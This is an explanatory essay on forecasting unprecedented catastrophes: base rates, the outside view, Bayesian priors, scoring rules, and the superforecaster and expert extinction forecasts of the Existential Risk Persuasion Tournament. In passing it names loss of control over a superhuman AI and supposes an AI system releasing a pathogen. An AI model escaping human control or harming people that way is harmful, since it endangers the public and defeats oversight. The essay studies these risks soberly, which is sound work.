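# Base rates and the expectation of normality in forecasting unprecedented catastrophes

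## What is a base rate, and what can it be for an event that has never happened?

A base rate is the frequency of an event among comparable past cases or periods. Forecasters use base rates as starting points. For example, someone who wants to know whether a new restaurant will survive its first year can find out what share of earlier restaurants did, and then adjust for whatever is special about this one. *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast* (Tolchard, 2022) recommends this approach to newcomers to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

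Forecasters can't start by counting past cases when a catastrophe is unprecedented. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) about such catastrophes, including whether humans will go extinct by 2100. The respondents had no earlier human extinctions to count.

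Counting past occurrences gives a bad estimate for an event that has never happened. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on language models that forecast events, includes a common formula for turning a count into a probability. If an event has happened k times in n years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is 1 − exp(−kt/n). Three floods in 50 years give a chance of 1 − exp(−0.6), or about 45%, of another in the next ten. If the event has never happened, k = 0 and the formula gives a chance of exactly zero, whether the record covers one year or a million.

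The fact that an event has never happened doesn't make its probability zero. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, imagine an asteroid of a size that strikes the Earth with probability 0.004 a year. The chance of a century without a strike is 0.996^100, or about 67%, so a century without one is likely even though the danger is real. Beck writes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, that a base rate of 0% is "rarely sensible". Much of the argument about forecasting extinction is over what should replace the zero.

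### The outside view and the inside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, or base-rate data, which is about how similar cases turned out.

A contractor who knows the drawings, crew and suppliers for a new office building can estimate when it will be finished by adding up the weeks each stage should need. This is the inside view, which means forecasting from the causes at work in the present case. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores these details and looks at how long such buildings usually take. The earlier buildings are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecaster counts a base rate. The share of them that finished late is the base rate of delay.

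The person who ignores the drawings would do better because the completion dates of past buildings already reflect the combined risk of mishaps, including ones nobody would have thought to list. A building finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other setbacks. Suppose ten independent mishaps could each delay the work, and each has a 5% chance. Any one of them looks safe to ignore, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky argued that intuition handles this sort of calculation poorly.

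Construction data fit the argument. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reported average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years.

The best-known illustration comes from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, in which Kahneman describes a team he belonged to in the 1970s that was writing a textbook for a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they needed about two more years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along and had still guessed about two years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke, which it surely was. He argues for the outside view instead on the general grounds that, with a well-chosen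 reference class, it produces a forecast in roughly the right range.

### Priors, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. People often use "prior" and "base rate" interchangeably, but Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the two differ. A base rate is a kind of data, and a prior can be based on such data or on anything else, including a theory or a hunch. A forecaster still needs a prior when no base rate is available.

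The other ingredient is the likelihood, which is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose that developers abandon 1% of building projects of some type. Suppose also that early cracks in the foundations appear in 50% of the projects that end in abandonment and in 5% of the others, so that cracks are ten times likelier if abandonment is coming. An inspector finds cracks. The probability of abandonment is now

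(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.005 / 0.0545 ≈ 9%.

Suppose developers will abandon 100 of 10,000 projects, and 50 of those 100 have cracks. Of the 9,900 projects they will finish, 495 have cracks. That makes 545 cracked projects, of which developers will abandon 50. Cracks are strong evidence that developers will abandon a project, since they are ten times as common among abandoned projects as among finished ones. But developers will still probably finish a cracked project, because they abandon so few projects overall.

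The effect of the same cracks depends on the prior. They raise a prior of 10% to 53%, and a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 0.1%. A prior of zero stays at zero however strong the evidence is. The main harm in basing the prior on a count of zero past events is therefore that the forecaster can't learn from any evidence.

In most sciences the choice of prior matters little, because estimates converge as data accumulate. Beard and colleagues note that evidence about existential risk is too sparse for this, so priors have a disproportionate influence. Two people who interpret the same evidence in the same way and calculate correctly can still reach estimates hundreds of times apart if their priors differ.

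### A frequency, a policy and a failing

The forecast "things will probably carry on as they are" can come from a measured frequency, a deliberate policy, or a psychological failing. People who argue about catastrophe often fail to distinguish these sources.

Some measured frequencies are a more reliable guide to probability than others. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. Beck compares this with a hypothetical record in which North Korea tests an intercontinental missile in 5% of years. Starting from 5% for next year may be good practice, but the government decides whether to test for political reasons that can change, not by a random draw with fixed odds.

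A status-quo prior is a starting probability that strongly favours things continuing as they have been. A forecaster can choose one without a count of past cases. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with funding from a US intelligence research agency, describes it as a tool. One question was whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for the French presidency before a date in April 2012. The participant began from a low probability, reasoning that people who launch a presidential bid rarely drop out before the contest starts, and then looked for evidence of change. Le Pen's party was reporting trouble collecting the endorsements that a candidate legally needs, but such trouble had kept its candidate off the ballot only once, in 1981, so the participant gave it limited weight.

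Normalcy bias is the tendency to underrate a threat because life has so far gone on as usual. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, surveyed 533 households in five Chinese cities prone to ice storms. In their statistical model, households with repeated but mild experience of freezing rain had a 75% probability of high "risk normalization", meaning they treated the hazard as familiar and manageable, and only a 12% probability of being well stocked with supplies and prepared for power cuts. The respondents were volunteers surveyed only once, so the study can't establish that the mild storms caused the complacency. The result fits older research on the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, where residents who came through the first shock without much damage tended to expect little damage from the aftershocks.

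These residents were right to treat an undamaged house as some evidence that the house is sturdy, but they gave it too much weight. A low forecast alone doesn't show whether a forecaster has a status-quo prior or normalcy bias, but the forecaster's response to new evidence can. A forecaster who starts at 1% and accepts that a new piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should move to about 9%. Staying at 1% after accepting this shows bias. If the forecaster instead disputes the factor of ten, the other side has to answer that argument.

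People can err towards alarm as well as complacency. In an experiment that Beck recounts, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that some personality sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. When people judged whether a sketch described an engineer, they relied on the description and largely ignored the proportions. The same habit would lead people judging the risk of a catastrophe to focus on a vivid story of doom and neglect a long record of nothing happening.

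### Three kinds of missing precedent

"It has never happened" covers some very different situations.

Large asteroid impacts are rare, but there is a record of them. An object about ten kilometres wide struck the Earth 66 million years ago and is the leading suspect in the mass extinction of that time. Astronomers have also worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by an asteroid of that size in the coming century. Few numbers in the field are as well founded. But it is a rate for impacts, so a forecaster who wants a rate for extinction must multiply it by the chance that an impact kills everyone. Scholars disagree about that chance even for a ten-kilometre asteroid. Rates based on a geological record can also be imprecise. For volcanic eruptions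 on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, one published range runs from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million.

Pandemics and wars have happened many times, but never at the size in question. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. A forecaster has to extrapolate from these smaller events to larger ones, which requires assuming a shape for the curve that relates size to frequency. Beard and colleagues describe studies that assume a power law for deaths from biological attacks and an exponential curve for deaths from influenza.

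The choice of curve can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity comes once a century, and one that kills at least 2% comes once in two centuries. A power law and an exponential curve can both fit these invented figures exactly. Under the power law, the frequency halves each time the death toll doubles, so a pandemic that kills at least 64% comes once in 6,400 years. Under the exponential curve, the frequency halves with every additional percentage point, so such a pandemic comes once in 2⁶³ centuries, which is tens of billions of times the age of the universe.

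Some dangers have no precedent at any size. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss the loss of control over a superhuman artificial intelligence, physics experiments that might set off something nobody has seen, and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are synthetic organisms with the opposite molecular handedness to all existing life, and immune systems might fail to stop them. For cases like these, forecasters sometimes look for something comparable that has already happened. For example, cosmic rays constantly collide at far higher energies than particle accelerators can reach, without causing disaster, which is some reassurance about accelerators.

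Another approach is to split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Two research teams used the same model of this kind to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to Beard and colleagues. The remaining option is to ask people how likely they think the event is. Every source on the threat from AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed in 2020 relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

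Kahneman and Tversky recognised this limit from the beginning. They wrote that some problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, are "essentially unique", so the expert has only singular information, meaning evidence about the case itself. Their partial solution was to forecast a different quantity. The cost of a wholly new product has no obvious reference class, but a forecaster can instead estimate the percentage by which the project will overrun its budget, using other development projects as the reference class.

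Kahneman and Tversky's method pulls a forecast towards the average of the class. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the editor's judgments correlate with actual sales at 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. A forecaster who uses this method will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet seen, an objection that bears directly on extinction. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that an imperfect forecaster can predict the few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting that many ordinary cases will be exceptional too.

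The reply is a good one for an editor who must settle on one figure. It is weaker when the question asks for a probability, because a forecaster can give extinction a 1% chance without predicting it. The same report also warns about the far ends of the range. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the true value should have fallen outside about 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time.

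### How a record can mislead

Even a forecaster with plenty of history to draw on may count the wrong cases. The logician John Venn observed in 1876 that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Tolchard gives the example of a party that has won 55% of all its national elections but only 30% of those in the past decade. Beck gives the example of American inflation in the early months of COVID-19. Annual inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, but in none of the previous 30. The recent period might well have seemed more relevant, but its base rate was zero just before prices surged. Beck admits to having stuck too closely to base rates at the time.

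Our survival may also distort the record, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it. Researchers call the resulting gap in the record the anthropic shadow and disagree about how much it matters.

The world may also have changed since the period a base rate describes. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, point out that when a rare disaster returns, it may strike a society quite unlike the one it struck before. One estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. They add the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems that support modern civilisation.

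The historical rate may need correcting upward or downward. Air travel, megacities and factory farms may make a global pandemic more likely than its historical rate suggests, while rising safety standards may make laboratory accidents less likely. For human-made dangers, the relevant history is short. The genus *Homo* has survived for well over a million years, but only the last 81 of them include nuclear weapons.

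## Why do skilled generalists start from the status quo, and when does that work?

Skilled forecasters start from the status quo because most of the changes they are asked about in tournaments and markets don't happen before the deadline. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) covers questions that superforecasters answered in the second year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) covers newer questions from public forecasting sites, most with deadlines between a week and five months away.

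| Questions | Number | Share resolving "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| IARPA tournament, second year | 123 | 19% |
| Metaculus tournament for AI systems, 2025 | 113 | 22% |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | 20 | 15% |
| Manifold, late 2025 | 44 | 18% |
| Polymarket, late 2025 | 126 | 11% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, late 2025 | 10 | 0% |

These shares are only a rough measure of how often things stay the same. A question like "Will a state of emergency be in effect in Samoa on April 30, 2025?" can resolve "yes" even if nothing changes. The late-2025 figures also leave out more than half of the questions asked, because they were still open in April 2026.

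Even so, knowing the usual share of questions that resolve "yes" can improve a forecaster's score considerably. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 12% of questions resolve "yes", as in the late-2025 set. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who answers 12% every time, without reading the questions, scores 0.12 × 0.88² + 0.88 × 0.12², or about 0.106, which is less than half as much error.

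The share of questions that resolve "yes" can jump when the world becomes less stable, so a base rate from calm years can fail when people most need a forecast. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, estimated that 54% of the site's yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes" since the start of March, against a historical average of about 30%. The count is rough, and Dubrawski relayed it secondhand on the Effective Altruism Forum, but it fits Beck's experience with inflation.

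### Does looking for comparison classes make people more accurate?

Starting from past frequencies also corrects a common error. Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. The Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015, tested whether training could help.

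The project randomly assigned some forecasters to receive training, which took an hour at most and covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging several estimates, and common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better, depending on the year. But the experiment tested these lessons together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of teaching comparison classes. In the first year, some forecasters instead took a course on thinking through scenarios, which didn't teach comparison classes, and they improved just as much.

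The evidence that using comparison classes improves accuracy is correlational. Trained forecasters could tick a box to say they had used one, and those who did were more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive", since people remember their own reasoning badly. They trained a text classifier on 200 written explanations, half of which used a comparison class, and ran it on 69,263 explanations from the tournament. Forecasters whose explanations scored higher for comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. Among 485 online workers in a later IARPA tournament, the correlation was 0.18.

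A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.18 for about 3%. Better forecasters also wrote longer explanations, but comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did. The analysis can't rule out that careful people both look for comparison classes and forecast well for other reasons.

The study of online workers also provides little evidence about rare events. To remove forecasts made when the answer was already obvious, Karvetski and colleagues dropped forecasts where the crowd's consensus was at least as good as putting 95% on the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. This would also remove most forecasts about events with a 1% chance of happening, because the crowd usually answers "no" with confidence and is usually right.

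Using a comparison class can also lead forecasters to expect change. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* includes questions about whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than in late October. About 14 years of records make it likely that January will be colder.

### Longer periods

The status quo is a safer bet over three months than over a century. Suppose an event has a hazard rate of 1% a year, so that each year it has a 1% chance of happening if it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens is about 0.25% within three months and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, within a century.

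Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored unusually long-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The researchers had picked countries where change seemed plausible, yet over 25 years change occurred in only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

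Always predicting "no change" is therefore a respectable strategy, but specialists in nuclear proliferation beat it by a wide margin on forecasts over 10 and 25 years. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Generalists mostly beat both rules too, but more narrowly. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists. With only 13 people in the 1988 sample and 34 in the 1997 sample, these results suggest at most that knowledge of causes can improve forecasts beyond a base rate on some subjects.

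The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. Someone who gives a change a 10% chance in five years, and expects the yearly risk to stay constant, should give it a 41% chance in 25 years. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more fell below the long-term figure calculated this way. This is a reason to be cautious about status-quo forecasts that run to the end of the century.

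### Learning about rare events from experience

People who learn the odds from experience tend to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read a description of the odds. The others could sample the outcomes as often as they liked by pressing two buttons on a screen, before choosing which gamble to play for money.

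One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, since it loses 3.2 points on average. It was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who had sampled. All six problems showed a gap in the predicted direction, though one gap could easily have been due to chance. Each percentage comes from only 25 people.

Small samples explain much of this. The students typically sampled each button about seven times. The chance of missing a 10% event in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so many of them would never have seen the big loss. For a 1% event, the chance is 93%.

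Psychologists have argued over whether small samples explain the whole effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) examines this question, and some evidence suggests they don't. When people know the odds and choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they switch to favouring the gamble, even though they knew about the rare loss from the start.

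The questions a forecaster has answered are also a sample, which may include no rare events. Someone who has answered 100 questions about independent events, each with a 1% chance, has a 37% chance of never having seen one happen. For 1-in-1,000 events, this rises to 90%. Still, the experiments don't transfer directly to tournaments, because Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to 20% as rare and measured choices, not stated probabilities. Forecasters can also use a comparison class to draw on records far longer than their own experience, but this helps much less with an event that has never happened.

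### Normalcy bias in disaster research

The studies of Chinese ice storms and the Loma Prieta earthquake offer some support for the idea that uneventful experience makes people complacent, but neither measures how accurate people's probabilities were. A household that fully expects an ice storm might still have no money for supplies. Stories of ignored warnings are also selective, because they usually start with a disaster that struck. People ignore plenty of warnings that come to nothing, but researchers have less reason to study those. A proper test would collect people's probabilities in advance and compare them with what happened, including false alarms. It would also include trained forecasters, since residents of a danger zone may reason quite differently from people who practise forecasting and get scored on it.

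### Why scores barely punish errors about rare events

Tournaments collect probabilities in advance, but they are badly suited to catching this mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the IARPA tournament used only questions where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

Adding rarer events would help less than one might think. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q. The expected Brier score is

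p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster who knows the true chance p of an event still gets an average Brier score of p(1 − p), and forecasting q instead adds (q − p)² to that average. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the forecast understates the risk tenfold, but the added penalty is only 0.009², or 0.000081. Making this error on a thousand questions adds about as much penalty in total as being off by 28 percentage points on one.

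Luck can easily outweigh a penalty this small. On 100 independent questions where the true chance is always 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, someone who said 0.1% each time gets a better score than someone who said 1%.

*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the score will "over-encourage prediction of very small or zero probabilities". An honest forecast still has the best expected score, because (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. But getting a rare event right improves the score so little that an ambitious forecaster should work on other questions instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who is clueless about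 the rare events but moderately good at the coin flips looks better, with a score of about 0.1.

The logarithmic score does more to punish such errors. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of zero for something that occurs earns an infinite penalty. Here is what two errors cost on average under each rule:

| Forecast | True chance | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
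|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.0163 |

The Brier score penalizes the tenfold understatement a hundredth as much as the error near 50%, while the logarithmic score penalizes the two almost equally. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for cataclysms for this reason. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) proposes a related score for rare events such as earthquakes, under which the penalty for the tenfold error would be about 0.0140.

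### What a good record can tell us about extinction forecasts

Better scoring methods still need some of the events to happen. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* includes 20 questions on whether some measure of conflict in a country would rise above ten times its recent average, and none did. If the events were independent and each had a 5% chance, there would still be a 36% chance of none happening, so we can't tell from this result whether 5% or 0.1% was the better forecast.

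In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said there is very little research on whether people are accurate at low probabilities. He thinks people may struggle to tell one in a million from 1%. If so, even the superforecasters' figure of about 1% for extinction by 2100 could be too high, so the difficulty of judging rare events doesn't automatically favour the pessimists.

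A single quiet period is weak evidence of who judged the risk of nuclear war better. In 1997, the proliferation specialists in the study by Tetlock and colleagues gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, as they would have whether the true chance had been 1% or 20%. If someone had used one, the specialists would have scored worse.

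A superforecaster's record is a good reason to trust their 15% over someone else's 50% on whether a government will fall this year. It also gives some indirect support to their views on extinction, because the habits behind it, such as checking past frequencies and resisting vivid stories, should be useful on any question. But a record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecast of 0.1% is better than one of 1%, and much of the disagreement about extinction is over differences of that size.

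## What did generalist forecasters say about extinction, and how have their short-range forecasts turned out?

The fullest evidence of what generalists think about extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which Karger and colleagues questioned superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the tournament from June to October 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, by Williams and the institute, lists 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The institute's summary of the AI results mistakenly swaps the last two figures; 89 superforecasters completed the initial survey.

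Karger described the design to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next the organisers merged the teams so that the two sides could argue, and at the end each team saw what other teams had forecast. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. They also got a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. Together they wrote more than five million words of explanation.

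A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the people alive died within a five-year period. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers, and rewarded those who did this accurately. Among both superforecasters and experts, people who were good at it gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right, because knowing what other people think is a different skill from knowing what will happen. Superforecasters also beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

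### The forecasts

These are the median forecasts for 2100, meaning the middle answer in each group:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

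The first two rows cover experts of every kind, while the rows on AI and nuclear war cover only specialists in those subjects. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* points out that natural causes include asteroids but not natural diseases.

The superforecasters' 1% is lower than the experts' 6%, but it is 250 times the superforecasters' own estimate for natural causes. If the risk is constant, it comes to about 1 in 7,800 a year. Like the experts, they attributed nearly all of the risk to human-made dangers, so they hadn't simply projected humanity's long survival forward. The two groups disagreed about how large those dangers are.

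The groups agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, for which forecasters have a historical record to consult. A 0.004% chance by 2100 is about 1 in 2 million a year, which is below the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year that one estimate derives from the survival of the genus *Homo*. Karger called this agreement one of his favourite findings because it suggests that experts aren't just gloomier about everything. Still, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear war, so a general sense of how fragile the world is seems to affect the forecasts too.

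On AI, experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether there will be a catastrophe at all. Experts thought one nearly six times as likely as superforecasters did. The two groups were closer on how often such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of 18% for superforecasters (0.38/2.13) and 25% for experts (3/12), though a ratio of medians may not match what any one person believes.

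The superforecasters' figures for separate causes of extinction add up to less than half of their 1% total. In a survey after the tournament, they gave extinction from pathogens a 0.012% chance. Adding this to their figures for AI, nuclear war and natural causes gives about 0.47%. Medians needn't add up exactly, and the rest may be a sensible allowance for dangers that no question named. People may also choose 1% simply to mean "small".

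Such small estimates can depend heavily on the format of the answer. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when respondents gave odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees replied that the format should matter less to experts, who had usually formed a view beforehand, and to superforecasters, who are more fluent in probabilities. That's plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter when the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of six.

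The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. The expert figure for extinction from pathogens, 1.01%, is the median of seven people's forecasts. The table is therefore better evidence of what superforecasters think than of what experts think.

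### How forecasters used base rates

The teams could draw on past pandemics when forecasting new ones. For a question about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, teams usually cited historical rates of between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, most often 0.3% to 0.35%, according to Williams and the institute. The teams disagreed about which centuries to include and how far to trust death tolls from the distant past.

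At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in the 78 years to 2100 is 1 − 0.997^78, or 21%, and at 0.35% it is 24%. Several teams did this calculation and got 20% to 24%. But the lowest rate that teams cited gives 7.5% and the highest gives 32%, so a forecaster could change the answer about fourfold by using different centuries to calculate the rate, before considering modern medicine.

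Most forecasters adjusted the historical rate downwards, citing antibiotics, faster vaccine development and better disease surveillance. One team argued that many of the worst epidemics struck people who had never been exposed to the disease, as when smallpox reached the Americas. In a connected world, an old disease can't do this to a whole continent again, so a disaster of that size would need a new pathogen. This is a good reason to leave some past epidemics out of the reference class, though this protection doesn't extend to new pathogens. Some also gave reasons to adjust upwards, including air travel, changing land use and ageing populations. Teams often listed considerations on both sides without weighing them, so a reader can see why a forecast fell below the base rate but not why it fell by the amount it did.

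When forecasting biological attacks, the teams debated whether to count failed attempts, suspected attacks, or cases where someone would have used a biological weapon if they could have got one. Most decided to count only attacks that would have met the terms of the question, and for most of the questions there were none. The exception was the question about an attack by a state that killed at least 1,000 people, since Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Some teams also counted the siege of Caffa in 1346 and the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples.

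Without a useful count, teams argued about motives and methods. Many doubted that a government would want a weapon it can't aim when it already has bombs. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want such a weapon as a deterrent, that some groups might want to kill indiscriminately, and that technology was making pathogens easier to build.

Superforecasters and experts gave fairly similar answers about laboratory escapes and attacks with biological weapons, but the experts' figure for extinction from pathogens was 84 times the superforecasters'. Williams and the institute suggest that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. The experts might also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

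### Arguing about AI without a precedent

For AI, forecasters had no comparable catastrophe to count at any scale. A few of the teams' explanations quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary address this directly. One team considered the difficulty of killing nearly everyone and called extinction very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Another wrote that people tend to "under-forecast 'defense' in these highly uncertain scenarios without a base rate". In other words, people can imagine a new threat more easily than the countermeasures they would invent against it.

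The first argument treats the lack of a precedent as evidence of a low rate. The strength of that evidence depends on how many opportunities there have been for such a catastrophe, and in 2022 nobody had yet built the kind of system the question was mainly about. The second argument is better because it identifies an error that forecasters could make. But it applies to any new danger, and doesn't show that defences against advanced AI would work.

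Some teams couldn't calculate a base rate from past catastrophes, so they looked at the record of past predictions instead. Sceptics pointed out that people had been wrongly predicting for decades that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive soon. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many others suspected recent progress was more of the same hype. On the other side, one team argued that most researchers ten years earlier would have given very low probabilities to what AI could do by 2022.

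Both track records are real, but they support opposite conclusions. The first covers bold claims about a distant goal, and the second covers particular abilities that arrived early. They only help estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and neither gives a base rate for catastrophe.

Sceptics also argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down the roughly two million people who live in the Sahara or the ten thousand or so who belong to uncontacted tribes. Yet the superforecasters' median forecasts imply a nearly one-in-five chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. The remoteness of these people therefore explains little of the gap between the two groups, who disagreed far more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether anyone would survive it.

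Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if both sides had been carefully updating on each other's evidence. They think participants were instead looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear of being proved wrong about 2100. In support of this reading, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

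The format may be partly to blame. Some participants complained afterwards about slow replies, hasty notes and teammates they knew only by anonymous usernames. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, had already described long-term debates as "prone to stall out because we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

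By mid-2025, reality had settled 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the main results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. This is the probability they had given to what then happened:

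| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems in mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better on all four questions, but still poorly. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess of 50%.

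Forecasters also seem to have underestimated AI spending. Superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by 2024, and experts expected $65 million. In September 2024, Karger thought both figures would turn out too low and the superforecasters' would be further off.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

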